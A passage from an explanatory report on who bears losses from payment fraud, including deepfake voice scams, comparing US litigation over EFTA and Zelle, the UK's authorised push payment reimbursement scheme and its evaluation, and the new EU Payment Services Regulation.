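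The district judge, Oetken, refused to dismiss the EFTA claims in *Opinion and Order* (January 2025). According to Adams and Reese's *Does Regulation E apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers?*, he accepted the state's division of a wire into at least three parts: from the customer to her bank, from her bank to the recipient's bank, and from that bank to the recipient. He held that the clause excludes only the middle part, so the online order and the resulting debit from the customer's account remain subject to EFTA. The CFPB had supported this reading in its brief, CFPB (2024), pointing out that on Citibank's view EFTA would not protect a customer when a scammer got into her online account and ordered a wire.

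Citibank makes four arguments on appeal, according to Adams and Reese.

- A "transfer of funds" ordinarily means the whole journey from sender to recipient. EFTA treats a cash withdrawal or a direct deposit as a single transfer, so it should treat a wire the same way.
- New York's reading would make the exclusion pointless. The part between the two banks involves no consumer account, so EFTA never covered it in the first place.
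- In 2010 Congress extended some EFTA protections to money that consumers send abroad. It would have had no need to do so if EFTA already covered consumer wires.
- For decades, regulators including the CFPB itself said that commercial wire law governs these payments.

The second argument is hard for New York to answer, since courts usually assume that Congress meant each clause to have an effect. A federal court in California relied on this argument in March 2026 when it refused to follow Judge Oetken, while courts in South Carolina and Colorado have followed him. Two federal appeals courts had earlier held that wires are exempt, but neither had considered the division into three parts. New York has a better argument from the statute's wording. Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026) notes that EFTA defines electronic transfers broadly, while the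 exclusion refers narrowly to transfers that financial institutions make over wire services.

Judge Oetken also allowed a claim about transfers made before the wire. A thief may first move a customer's savings into the account he plans to empty, and the judge held that this internal transfer can itself be unauthorised. Citibank answers that the customer benefits from money arriving in her own account and so loses nothing. This argument could matter because a transfer meets the definition of unauthorised only if it brings the consumer no benefit.

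The judge who let Citibank appeal early said that he didn't expect the bank to win but that its arguments "merit serious consideration" (Perera, 2025, *Citi Gets NY AG's Suit Paused For 2nd Circ. Review*). The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, heard the case on 6 April 2026, and the panel seemed responsive to the bank (Perera, 2026, *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'*). The case was still pending in May, and no report of a decision had appeared by early December. A win for New York would only let its claims go forward, because the appeal is about whether to dismiss them. It also wouldn't help a customer who sent the wire herself, because New York's theory brings the payment order under EFTA without making it unauthorised.

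### The litigation over Zelle

Most payments over Zelle, the instant-transfer service, don't raise the wire question, but the customer's right to a refund under Regulation E still depends on whether she authorised the payment. If a thief gets into her account and sends the money, the regulation applies. If he persuades her to send it, the regulation gives her no right to a refund. Since 2023 Zelle's own rules have required refunds for some impostor scams, such as when a caller poses as the customer's bank, but they probably don't cover a caller who poses as her son.

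The CFPB sued Zelle's operator, Early Warning Services, in December 2024, but dropped the case the following March and cannot bring it again. New York's attorney general then filed a similar suit (Associated Press, *New York sues Zelle after Trump’s CFBC drops similar case*, 2025). She alleges that fraudsters stole more than $1 billion from consumers because the operator refused to adopt critical safety features. The case went to federal court and returned to state court in February 2026.

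On 20 July 2026 Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond allowed nearly all of New York's claims against Zelle to proceed. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG’s Suit Over ‘Rampant’ Fraud* (2026), she found that the state had sufficiently alleged that the company put convenience and market dominance ahead of consumer safety, despite objections from its partner banks. Zelle plans to appeal. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that the ruling decides only whether the allegations are legally sufficient, so New York still has to prove them.

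New York is suing over how the operator designed and ran the network, and that conduct was the same whether a thief or a customer sent the payment. If the state wins, the operator could have to pay for losses on payments that customers authorised. Seven large banks own the operator, so they would bear some of the cost indirectly.

### The United Kingdom after Philipp v Barclays

In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 govern the first version of the scam. They are based on the EU's 2015 payment services directive and are separate from the Payment Services Regulation that the EU is now adopting. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record showing that someone passed its security checks isn't necessarily enough. If it can't prove this, it must refund her by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and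 reports them.

The bank may charge her up to £35 if a thief used a lost or stolen card or security details, but not if she couldn't have noticed the theft before the payment. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent about keeping her details safe. Gross negligence means carelessness well beyond an ordinary mistake. Posting a video in which she speaks would hardly count, so the bank bears the £5,000.

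In the second version, the bank did what its customer told it to. The leading case on whether a bank should do more is *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). In March 2018 fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband that they were helping an official investigation and needed to move their savings to safety. She instructed Barclays to make two payments totalling £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She later sued the bank, arguing that it should have recognised the signs of a scam and held the payments.

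Her argument relied on the Quincecare duty, named after an earlier case about a company whose chairman misappropriated money it had borrowed. Under that duty, a bank must not carry out a payment instruction from a customer's representative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the representative is defrauding the customer. The Court of Appeal thought the duty could also protect an individual customer whom a fraudster had tricked into giving the instruction herself.

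The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lord Leggatt explained that the Quincecare duty comes from a bank's ordinary duty to find out what its customer wants and to do it with reasonable care. A dishonest director has no real authority to steal from his company, so if there are warning signs, the bank has reason to doubt that the company wants the payment. Mrs Philipp had given a clear instruction herself, so the bank's duty was to carry it out promptly. It owed her no general duty to consider whether the payment was wise.

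The deception didn't change this. Fraud can allow a victim to cancel a transaction with the person who deceived her, but Barclays hadn't deceived Mrs Philipp and didn't know that anyone else had. The court said that whether banks should reimburse such victims was a question of social policy for regulators, the government and Parliament. It left her one narrower claim, that Barclays should have acted faster to recover the money after it learned of the fraud.

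British banks can now hold suspicious payments, but this power doesn't oblige them to refund a customer when they don't use it. The woman in Leeds can usually get her money back because Parliament and the Payment Systems Regulator have since made reimbursement compulsory for domestic transfers. Those rules don't apply to international payments, so they still wouldn't cover Mrs Philipp's £700,000.

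### Refund first, argue later

Under EU law the bank must also refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Until recently it was less clear what should happen if the bank thought the customer had been grossly negligent. The Court of Justice answered this on 15 October 2026 in a Polish case given the fictitious name Tukowiecka.

*Payment services* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its judgment, describes a woman who was selling something on an online platform when a supposed buyer sent her a link to confirm the sale. The link led to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details. The thief used them to transfer about €700 to his own account. She told her bank the next day, but it refused to refund her, saying she had been grossly negligent with her login details.

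The court held that the bank had to refund her first. The bank may delay only if it reasonably suspects that the customer herself committed fraud, and it must report its grounds to the national authority. After refunding her, it can seek the money back if it proves that her gross negligence caused the loss. The court reasoned that the duty to refund immediately would otherwise be ineffective, because the customer would have to bear the trouble and expense of starting proceedings.

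For €700, neither side has much reason to go to court, so whoever holds the money during the dispute will often keep it. Under the ruling, the customer holds it, though she may still have to repay everything. An American customer who fell for the same link and reported it the next day would be liable for at most $50, because negligence doesn't raise that limit under Regulation E.

The EU's new Payment Services Regulation will give much of that advantage back to the bank. Article 56 of the agreed text (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) lets a bank withhold the refund if it has "objectively justified reasons" for suspecting gross negligence and gives them to the customer in writing. The bank then has 15 business days from learning of the payment to investigate, after which it must either refund her or justify its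 refusal and tell her where she can complain. A customer who reports a theft on a Monday would get her money by Tuesday under Tukowiecka, but under the new rule she might wait three weeks and then be refused. She would then have to start the complaint herself, which the court wanted to avoid.

Banks can fairly say that money paid to a grossly negligent customer may be hard to recover. Article 55 of the new text also limits how they can use the delay. The burden of proof stays with the bank, which must invite the customer to explain what happened before it decides that she authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. It can't treat her silence alone as proof against her.

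Tukowiecka will govern claims for some time yet, because the new EU regulation will apply only 21 months after it enters into force, so probably from late 2028. The Council of the EU adopted its position on the regulation on 29 October by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved the text on 1 December, and Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026).

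In the first version of the scam, the bank would struggle to withhold the refund under either rule. Article 49 of the new text confirms that a payment isn't authorised if a third party initiated it without the customer's consent. She gave the thief no login details, so the bank has little basis for calling her grossly negligent. It might insist that she made the call herself, but it would then in effect be accusing her of lying, an allegation of fraud it would have to support.

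The new regulation could also stop this theft earlier. When someone remotely activates a mobile banking app on an existing account, the bank will have to delay the activation by four hours unless the customer has changed that setting. It will also have to notify the customer through different channels. The woman might still be asleep when the four hours end, but the thief could no longer empty the account within minutes of his call.

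In the second version, she consented to the payment, so she bears the €5,000 loss under the present directive and would still bear it under the new regulation. The regulation's new refund for impersonation covers callers who pose as the customer's own bank. The Portugal Brief confirms that the refund does not cover a stranger posing as a relative.

### Payments between the two cases

Many scams mix the two methods. A caller may tell a customer that a thief is emptying her account and she must stop him. If she reads out a passcode and the caller uses it to pay himself, the payment is unauthorised in all three places, although a British or European bank may argue that she was grossly negligent. If she makes the payment herself because the caller says it is going to a new, safe account, it is authorised.

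Now suppose the caller sets up the payment and she presses "approve" in her own banking app because he says this will cancel it. She has passed every security check, but she never meant to pay anyone. Article 49 requires consent to "the execution of the payment transaction", and Article 55 provides that authentication by itself is not necessarily proof of consent. She could argue that she consented only to a cancellation. The bank would reply that the screen showed the amount and the recipient, and she approved what it showed. Her refund may then depend on what the screen said and how much of it she read during a frightening phone call.

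### The case for and against the distinction

The best reason for the distinction is that it matches what a bank can know. A bank can design its own security checks, so if it chose to accept a voice as proof of identity, it makes sense for it to bear the loss when a cloned voice passes the check. But it usually can't hear the conversation in which a fraudster posing as a customer's son asks for money, and questioning every clear instruction would delay many honest payments.

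The distinction is also fairly easy to apply, because deciding who authorised a payment usually takes less evidence than deciding which of several firms could have prevented a scam. And it gives customers less to gain from inventing scams.

Better deception weakens some of these arguments. When the clone of the son is nearly perfect, the mother who pays may have been no more careless than the woman who slept through the theft, yet only the mother bears the £5,000 loss. The receiving bank may have made the same mistake in both cases by opening an account for a mule, but that mistake has no effect under a test based only on the customer's consent.

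The authorisation test also gives banks uneven incentives. A sending bank that reimburses customers for thefts through its phone line, but not for scams in which they send the money themselves, has good reason to replace a voice-only check and much less reason to improve its scam warnings. Thieves can then switch to scams, which only require a customer to mistake a cloned voice for her son's, once the bank makes phone-line theft harder by requiring a registered device as well as a voice.

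Voice cloning also makes the test harder to apply. Suppose the bank has a recording of a caller who sounds like its customer, but she says it wasn't her. The recording used to be strong evidence, but a good clone would sound the same. Because the bank has the burden of proof, it will need other evidence, such as the device, the location and who controls the account that received the money. A dishonest customer could exploit this by phoning the bank herself, sending £5,000 to a friend and blaming a clone. So the risk of false claims, which is a reason not to refund authorised payments, now applies to refunds for unauthorised payments as well.

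These objections may be good reasons not to use the mother's consent to decide who bears the loss, but they don't show that her payment was unauthorised. She wanted her bank to send the money, and a bank that refused her instruction on an ordinary day would have failed her. Lawmakers can separate the question of whether a payment was authorised from the question of who bears the loss. The UK has left Philipp in place, so a bank must still follow a clear instruction, but the law now requires refunds for many of the payments that Philipp covers.

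## Reimbursement split between two banks in the United Kingdom

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams who send money within the country. The victim's bank pays first and then recovers half from the bank that received the money.

Before that, refunds depended on a voluntary code that many large banks had signed, and receiving banks generally paid nothing. Frontier Economics reports in its evaluation of the new scheme that the signatories refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023. Other firms refunded 17%, not counting TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

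Parliament required the change in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Payment Systems Regulator then made Pay.UK, which operates Faster Payments, write it into that system's rules, and the Bank of England adopted similar rules for CHAPS, its system for large same-day payments. The scheme protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), it covers every type of APP fraud, whatever methods the scammer used. A victim therefore doesn't have to prove that the scammer used a deepfake.

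### A £10,000 claim

Suppose the scammer video-calls the woman in Leeds, imitating her son's face as well as his voice, and she sends £10,000 by Faster Payments to a mule account at another British bank. She learns the truth that weekend and tells her own bank at 10 a.m. on Monday, well within the time limit of 13 months from the last payment in the scam.

Pay.UK's *FPS Reimbursement Rules* (2026) give her bank two business hours to notify the receiving bank. The receiving bank then has until the end of Thursday to send any relevant information, such as evidence that its customer was a genuine seller. Her bank alone decides the claim, but it can't finish its assessment until the receiving bank has replied or the deadline has passed. It has to pay her by the following Monday, five business days after her report.

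Her bank can pause the deadline if it needs more information from her, the receiving bank or the police. It can do this more than once, but it must decide by the 35th business day, about seven weeks after she reported the scam. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's dashboard (2026).

Her bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, so she receives at least £9,900. Frontier found that firms that had not signed the old code applied an excess in 93% of cases, compared with 53% for firms that had.

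### Carelessness and vulnerability

The bank can refuse to refund her if she took part in the fraud or made a dishonest claim. It can also refuse if it shows that she was grossly negligent in failing to meet the four-part "consumer standard of caution".

- She should pay attention to warnings from her bank or from a national authority such as the police.
- She should report the scam promptly once she discovers or suspects it.
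- She should answer reasonable requests for information about her claim.
- She should let the bank report the scam to the police, or report it herself.

Only the part about warnings concerns what she did before she paid. Nothing in the standard requires her to ring her son back or look for flaws in the video, so a bank that gave her no warning has little basis for refusing to reimburse her. A general notice about scams isn't enough either, because the warning has to be specific and clearly assess how likely the payment is to be a scam, according to the law firm Allen & Overy. Even if she ignored such a warning, the bank would have to show that doing so was grossly negligent.

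The bank can't apply the standard or the excess to a customer whose vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves from the scam. The regulator defines a vulnerable consumer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams PSP information sheet*, banks should also consider how the excess would affect someone with little money to fall back on.

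A claimant's chances of reimbursement depend partly on where she banks. In Frontier's data, some firms classed 2% of claimants as vulnerable, and others as many as 38%. One firm refused more than a quarter of claims because of the claimant's lack of caution, while several never refused a claim for that reason.

### How the banks divide the cost

If a customer loses £10,000 and her bank refunds £9,900 after deducting the £100 excess, the receiving bank must pay half the refund, £4,950, within five business days of her bank sending it the details. If her bank waives the excess, she gets the full £10,000. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Policy clarifications* explain that the receiving bank may still deduct half of the £100, so it pays £4,950 and her bank bears £5,050. If she is vulnerable, her bank cannot deduct the excess, so each bank should presumably pay £5,000.

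This arrangement lets the sending bank decide how to spend another firm's money. It can't claim a contribution for a payment the scheme doesn't cover, even if it has already refunded the customer. But some of Frontier's interviewees said large banks could be unwilling to investigate small claims that smaller receiving firms wanted to examine before paying.

The receiving bank may also find some of the money still in the mule account. Sending firms recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, and recovered some money in 28% of them. At the average rate of 16%, £1,600 of the £10,000 would come back, leaving a loss of £8,400.

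If the thief has moved the money to a second mule account, the firm holding that account owes nothing, because the victim didn't pay into it. This may help explain why firms reported fewer new controls on onward transfers than on payments to and from their customers.

### Larger losses, foreign accounts and cryptocurrency

The scheme's limit is £85,000 per claim. Leaving aside the excess, if the woman loses £120,000, her bank must refund £85,000 and recovers £42,500 of that from the receiving bank. She bears the other £35,000, even if she is vulnerable. Reporting the payments separately wouldn't help, because the limit applies to all linked claims together. Her bank may refund the £35,000 voluntarily, but it can't recover half of that from the receiving bank. Firms that had signed the old code refunded 37% of the value above the limit on average, and individual firms refunded between none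 and almost all of it.

The limit affects few victims. More than 99% of reimbursable claims are below it, and over 95% of the total value of reimbursable claims stays within the scheme.

The scheme doesn't cover her if she sends the £10,000 directly to a foreign account, but it does if she pays a British mule who sends the money abroad a minute later, because coverage depends on the account that received her own payment. If the mule has an account at her bank, the bank can move the money on its own books without using Faster Payments, in which case the scheme doesn't apply. The consumer group Which? (2026) reported sharp increases in scams that used international transfers and transfers within one bank.

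When a scam involves cryptocurrency, reimbursement depends on who controls the account at the exchange. Suppose the scammer persuades her to open an account in her own name, send £10,000 to it, buy cryptocurrency and send that to him. Her bank transfer went to an account she controlled, so it wasn't an APP scam payment under the rules. The cryptocurrency went to the scammer, but not over Faster Payments, so she isn't reimbursed for that either.

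If the scammer opened the exchange account in her name and kept the password, she did not control the account, and her transfer to it may qualify for reimbursement. If she was manipulated into opening the account herself, the Payment Systems Regulator's *PSR APP Scams engagement Session 7* (2024) says the answer "depends on control". Control could be hard to establish if, for example, she had the password but the scammer operated the account through software on her computer.

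She would be better off if the scammer had told her to move the money through a second bank instead of an exchange. If she moves it to her own account at another British bank and pays the mule from there, that bank is the sending bank and has to refund her.

| What happened | Customer bears | Sending bank bears | Receiving bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 to a mule at another UK bank, with the excess | £100 | £4,950 | £4,950 |
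| The same, but the customer is vulnerable | £0 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| £120,000 to a mule at another UK bank, ignoring the excess | £35,000 | £42,500 | £42,500 |
| £10,000 directly to a foreign account | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
| £10,000 through a crypto account that she controls | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |

These figures assume that nobody recovers any money and that the banks make no voluntary refunds. A customer who disagrees with her bank's decision can still complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

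### How Frontier measured the effect

Frontier published its evaluation on 1 July 2026. It requested data from 23 payment firms and interviewed banks, consumer groups and others. It estimated the trend in losses using data from 19 firms, which handle 95% of Faster Payments, and scaled their figures up to the whole market.

Frontier compared April to December 2023 with October 2024 to September 2025. It left out the nine months in between because the regulator had settled the policy in December 2023 and firms may have started preparing. It assigned each scam to the month when the victim paid and counted only losses that victims reported within six months. Otherwise the later period would have looked better simply because some victims hadn't yet noticed their losses.

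Losses peak in summer, so a simple average could mislead. Frontier estimated the change with a linear regression of this form:

monthly losses = a + b × after + summer effects

Here "after" is 1 for months under the scheme and 0 for months in the 2023 period, and the summer effects are separate adjustments for June, July, August and September. The number b is the average monthly change after those adjustments, a fall of about 21%, or £73 million a year. Because people were sending more money, scam losses fell further as a share of the amount sent, from £181 to £116 per £1 million.

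The fall is too large to be ordinary monthly variation (p < 0.00001), but that statistic doesn't identify the cause. The scheme began for every firm at the same time, so Frontier had no control group of similar, unaffected firms. The estimate b could therefore also include the effects of anything else that changed between 2023 and 2025.

Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of the value of all APP losses in the data, many of which the scheme doesn't cover. Losses fell as the refund rate rose, so firms paid about the same total in refunds as before. The change for individual firms ranged from paying £14 million a year less to paying £18 million a year more.

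Firms also spent more on preventing fraud and running the scheme. Frontier estimated these added costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, of which £31 million to £42 million was for detection and prevention. It scaled that estimate up from 17 firms, which had difficulty separating the cost of the scheme from spending they would have made anyway.

UK Finance (2026) objected that counting scams by payment date misses investment and romance frauds, which victims are slow to report. Its own figures, which count cases by the date they close, show APP losses rising by 19% in 2025. The objection doesn't invalidate the 21% fall, because Frontier applied the same six-month cut-off before and after. When Frontier regrouped its data by claim date and removed investment scams, the two sources broadly agreed. But investment scams made up 38% of the APP losses UK Finance recorded in 2025, and Frontier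 accepts that it can't yet tell whether they fell.

### Did the rule cause the fall?

The best evidence comes from differences between firms. Frontier calculated each firm's inbound fraud rate, which is the value of scam payments that reached its accounts as a share of all money received. The five firms with the highest rates in 2023 cut them by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no cut at all.

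A change in liability should produce roughly this pattern. Receiving firms had paid almost nothing for scams and now had to pay half, so the firms that received the most scam money relative to their size had the most to lose. If losses had fallen because the public became warier or scammers turned to other countries, we would expect a more even fall across firms.

Interviews support this explanation. One firm that hadn't signed the old code said its chief executive had ordered a review of fraud controls because of the new liability, which it called "the main driver behind the investment". It then introduced payment holds, new machine-learning models and closer monitoring of incoming money, and its losses were about 50% below its forecast. Firms that had signed the code already refunded many of their own customers, so they more often said the rule had sped up existing plans, especially for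 detecting mule accounts.

However, the same pattern could arise by chance through regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more typical ones. Suppose a small payment firm normally received £500 of scam money per £1 million, but in 2023 a gang used it for mule accounts and the rate doubled to £1,000. When the gang moved on, the rate would fall by 50% without any new controls. The firms with the worst rates in 2023 will tend to be ones that had an unusually bad year.

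This probably explains some of the difference, particularly at small firms, where one gang can change the rate greatly. It also seems to partly explain the outbound figures, which cover scam payments that a firm's own customers sent. The five worst firms cut those rates by 43% to 88%, while results among the five best ranged from a 36% cut to a 64% increase.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern. It could explain the 94% cut only if almost all of that firm's 2023 rate was temporary, and even the smallest cut among the five worst inbound firms was 52%. The highest inbound rates were also 25 to 40 times the lowest, which suggests lasting differences in how firms checked their customers. Picking out firms after a bad year doesn't explain the 21% fall in losses across the market, because that figure doesn't depend on which firms are picked. Ranking firms by their 2022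 rates and then measuring how their rates changed after 2023 would be a useful check, because a single bad year couldn't affect both the ranking and the starting point.

Other causes could have affected the same firms most. Those with high rates often had less developed controls, and they may have been improving them as they grew or because regulators were pressing them over financial crime. The regulator had also started publishing fraud figures that named some of the worst receiving firms, though most firms told Frontier that this made little difference to their spending.

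The name check, Confirmation of Payee, is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the improvement. It expanded in October 2023 and again in October 2024. Frontier argues that these expansions probably had little effect on total losses, since the largest banks had used the check since 2020 and it already covered about 90% of transactions. But if the expansions mainly reached smaller firms, they could have reduced fraud at the firms that improved most.

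The evidence therefore supports Frontier's conclusion that the scheme caused at least part of the fall, but it doesn't show how much. The Payment Systems Regulator, which commissioned the evaluation, attributed the whole £73 million to the policy in an announcement.

### Did customers become less careful?

Before the scheme began, critics warned of moral hazard. Frontier found that firms refused about 3% of claims by value, and 4% by number, because the customer had not been cautious enough. They refused another 0.5% by value because the customer had taken part in the fraud.

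The 3% is weaker evidence than it may seem. It counts only customers whom a bank could show to be grossly negligent, and firms told Frontier that this was hard to do even when they thought a customer had been careless. A customer who no longer bothers to ring her son back would normally get her refund, so she wouldn't appear in the 3%. A few firms also suspected that false claims had increased but lacked the evidence to refuse them.

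Awareness of the scheme is more informative. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew of the policy, and people can't rely on a refund they don't know about. If those who knew had originally been as likely to fall for a scam as everyone else, their likelihood of falling for one would have had to rise by about 42% to increase the total number of scams by 10%. That seems a large change for a refund that victims get only after a distressing experience and a claim, which only half of them make.

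Claims didn't surge either. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims*, customers made 126,000 claims between October 2024 and June 2025, about 15% fewer than in the same months a year earlier. The scheme doesn't cover payments made before it began, which would lower the count in its first months, and better controls at banks could have offset some extra carelessness. Still, the evidence so far is against customers having become much more careless. That could change as more people learn about the scheme, and some customers may already have expected refunds for years because their banks had signed the voluntary code.

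### Did scammers move elsewhere?

Most of the people Frontier interviewed thought that scammers had moved at least some of their activity to payments that the scheme doesn't cover. Personal account holders' losses to international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several years of little change. Losses to scams in which the victim paid a crypto exchange rose from about £59 million to £153 million.

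The timing of the international increase fits that explanation. If the scheme caused the whole £39 million increase, that would offset more than half of the £73 million fall. The scheme would also have left the victims of those scams worse off, because a person who sends £10,000 abroad has no right to the £9,900 refund they would get for a domestic payment.

The crypto figures are less certain. They are scaled up to the market from 13 firms that account for 56% of Faster Payments transactions. Crypto losses had also been growing steadily since the second quarter of 2023, before the regulator settled the policy, and greater use of cryptocurrency probably explains some of the growth.

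The £73 million fall already accounts for most of the £94 million increase in crypto scams, because most firms included payments to exchanges in the data that Frontier used. Other domestic scams must therefore have fallen by more than £73 million. A few firms left crypto payments out, so only the part of the increase missing from the data should be subtracted from the fall.

Frontier's estimate of the scheme's overall value depends heavily on the international scams.

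| Calculation, in £ million a year | Result |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in losses | 73 |
| Less added costs of 44 to 56 | 17 to 29 |
| Plus 18, if scams that victims report late fell at the same rate | 35 to 47 |
| Less 39, if the scheme caused the whole international increase | −4 to 8 |

This calculation excludes refunds because they move a loss from a customer to a bank without reducing it. Frontier estimates that customers are £73 million a year better off, made up of £39 million in higher refunds and £34 million in avoided losses that nobody would have refunded before.

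The calculation also leaves out the cost of delaying genuine payments. Before the scheme began, the regulator estimated that cost at £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting it from the last line gives a result between −£29 million and £2 million.

Frontier still believes the scheme was worthwhile overall, because scams would probably have increased without it. UK Finance said in City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) that AI had made it easier to commit fraud and to imitate a victim's friends and family. If losses would otherwise have grown by 10% from their 2023 level, preventing that growth would add about £35 million a year to the benefits, enough for them to exceed the costs, including the cost of delays. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much losses would have grown.

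### Results and rule changes since the evaluation

The regulator updated its dashboard on 30 July 2026 to include claims closed up to the end of March. Over the scheme's first 18 months, firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of the value of reimbursable claims. That is higher than Frontier's 65% because it excludes claims that firms rejected or judged to be outside the scheme. Of about 438,300 claims made in that time, 301,500 were reimbursable, so the 88% excludes nearly a third of claims. Refusals for lack of caution fell to 2% of claims in the first quarter of 2026.

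Firms refunded £72.6 million in that quarter, the most since the scheme began. Scams were not necessarily increasing, because the scheme covers only payments made after it started and some claims take a long time to arrive. The number of reimbursable claims was 5% higher than in the previous quarter but 6% lower than in the third quarter of 2025.

UK Finance's figures for the first half of 2026 are more worrying. Business Quarter reports that APP cases rose 25% on a year earlier to 138,345, and that about 69% of them were purchase scams. Victims of purchase scams usually notice quickly that their goods haven't arrived, so old payments probably explain little of the increase. Investment scams cost £126.3 million, 14% more than the half-year average for 2025. Some of those claims will concern payments made before October 2024, but the figure gives little support to Frontier's assumption that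 investment scams fell in line with the rest. The 21% fall was in the scheme's first year and may not have lasted.

The scheme's main terms haven't changed since it began. A new version of the Faster Payments rules took effect on 1 May 2026, but the changes were mostly technical. For example, a receiving bank can now pay its half by another payment method in exceptional cases.

The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December 2026, which may lead to larger changes. It will cover claims that a bank can't resolve within 35 business days and the "returns" that fake investment schemes sometimes pay victims. The regulator will also consider clearer guidance on the standard of caution and on payments between a customer's own accounts, and new requirements to collect data on the online platforms that scammers use.

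The regulator has also discussed the 13-month time limit with banks and consumer groups but has not committed to changing it. Refundee, a company that represents victims, found that its clients took an average of up to 18 months to report an investment scam. Its 594 cases may not be typical, but they suggest that many victims of convincing investment scams could lose their right to a refund before they discover the fraud. The regulator expects to announce its decisions in May 2027 and to bring any changes into force within six months.

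## Liability for a failed duty in the European Union, Singapore and Australia

British banks have to refund most scam victims even when neither the sending nor the receiving bank did anything wrong. In the European Union, Singapore and Australia, a firm generally pays only if it neglected a particular duty, such as checking the payee's name or blocking a known phishing link. If every firm did its duty, the customer usually bears the loss. The EU is adding one exception, a refund for consumers who pay a scammer posing as their own bank.

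### When the EU rules take effect

The new EU rules are in the Payment Services Regulation, which still needs Parliament's final vote on 14 December 2026. Sources disagree about when the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position. The Portugal Brief gives 5 November, but Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, a news agency report from 29 October, confirms the earlier date that Berryman found in the Council's own records, so the earlier date is almost certainly right. Berryman explains that Parliament's online tracker shows the Council's position only after the plenary is told it has arrived, which may explain the later date.

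The chair of Parliament's economic committee said in May that she would recommend accepting the text without amendments. If Parliament does so, the text only has to be signed and published. Most of the rules will probably apply from late 2028, and the wider name check six months later.

### A failed name check

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before sending a euro transfer. The regulation will extend this check to all credit transfers. Under Article 57, if a bank fails to make the check properly and the payment goes wrong as a result, the sending bank must refund the whole amount without delay. If the receiving bank caused the failure, it must compensate the sending bank.

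Suppose the woman in Leeds had her account in France. The caller with her son's voice asks for €5,000, and she types in the garage's name, but the account belongs to a mule called Novak. The receiving bank's system wrongly confirms the name. Under Article 57, her bank refunds the €5,000 and recovers it from the receiving bank. The article applies whoever the caller pretended to be, so it can help the victim of a deepfake.

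It doesn't help her if the check correctly reports a mismatch and she pays anyway, or if the caller has given her Novak's real name, because in both cases the check has worked.

Banks also have a possible defence in the wording of Article 57. It applies to a "defectively executed" payment, but Article 74 treats a payment as correctly executed if it followed the account number the payer supplied. A bank could argue that the €5,000 went exactly where she sent it. A court would probably still side with the customer, because on that reading Article 57 would apply to almost no payments, and the regulation's preamble refers to a defective transfer "which results from" a failed check.

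### A scammer who poses as the bank

Article 59 can require a bank to refund a customer even if the bank met all its duties. According to the final compromise text from the Council of the European Union, the refund depends on five conditions.

- The victim is a consumer rather than a business.
- The scammer pretended to be the consumer's own bank or other payment firm.
- The scammer used a communication channel attributed to that firm, such as its telephone number, email address, website or app. A fake copy of the website or app counts.
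- The deception led the consumer to authorise the payment.
- The consumer told the bank without undue delay after discovering the fraud, and reported it to the police.

The bank has 15 business days from receiving the notice and the police report to refund the full amount or justify a refusal. It can refuse if it proves that the consumer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. Unlike the British refund, the refund has no excess or upper limit, so a consumer who loses €120,000 can recover all of it. The outer time limit is 18 months from the payment, five months longer than in the UK.

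The customer's bank pays the whole refund and can recover from the receiving bank only the part of that liability attributable to the receiving bank. A receiving bank that opened a mule account after careful checks may therefore pay nothing, whereas under the British rules it would owe half.

The condition about channels matters for voice cloning. If a scammer clones the voice of a customer's usual adviser and makes the bank's number appear on her phone, she meets the condition. If he uses the same clone from an unknown mobile number, he is still pretending to be her bank, but he isn't using a channel attributed to it. She could argue that her adviser's voice is such a channel, but that would be difficult because the examples in the preamble are all numbers, addresses, websites and apps.

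Article 59 does not cover a deepfake of a son, employer or police officer, however convincing, because the impersonator does not claim to be the bank. The article could still apply if a fake police officer tells the customer to expect a call from her bank and an accomplice then calls from what looks like the bank's number, because the accomplice is impersonating the bank.

The lawmakers acknowledge in the preamble that scammers can manipulate consent, so it is "no longer possible" to limit refunds to unauthorised payments. But they considered a refund for every scam disproportionate and very expensive for banks, and worried it might make customers less careful. British evidence so far gives little support to the worry about carelessness. The cost to banks is a stronger objection, since an unlimited refund could be very large.

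Article 107 lets individual countries grant more favourable refund rights for authorised transfers "as referred to in Articles 57 and 59". A country could presumably drop the condition about channels. It is less clear that it could add refunds for scams that use deepfaked relatives, because Article 59 doesn't refer to that kind of scam.

### Banks that miss the warning signs

The woman whose son's voice was cloned has three other possible routes to a refund. Each depends on a mistake by a bank.

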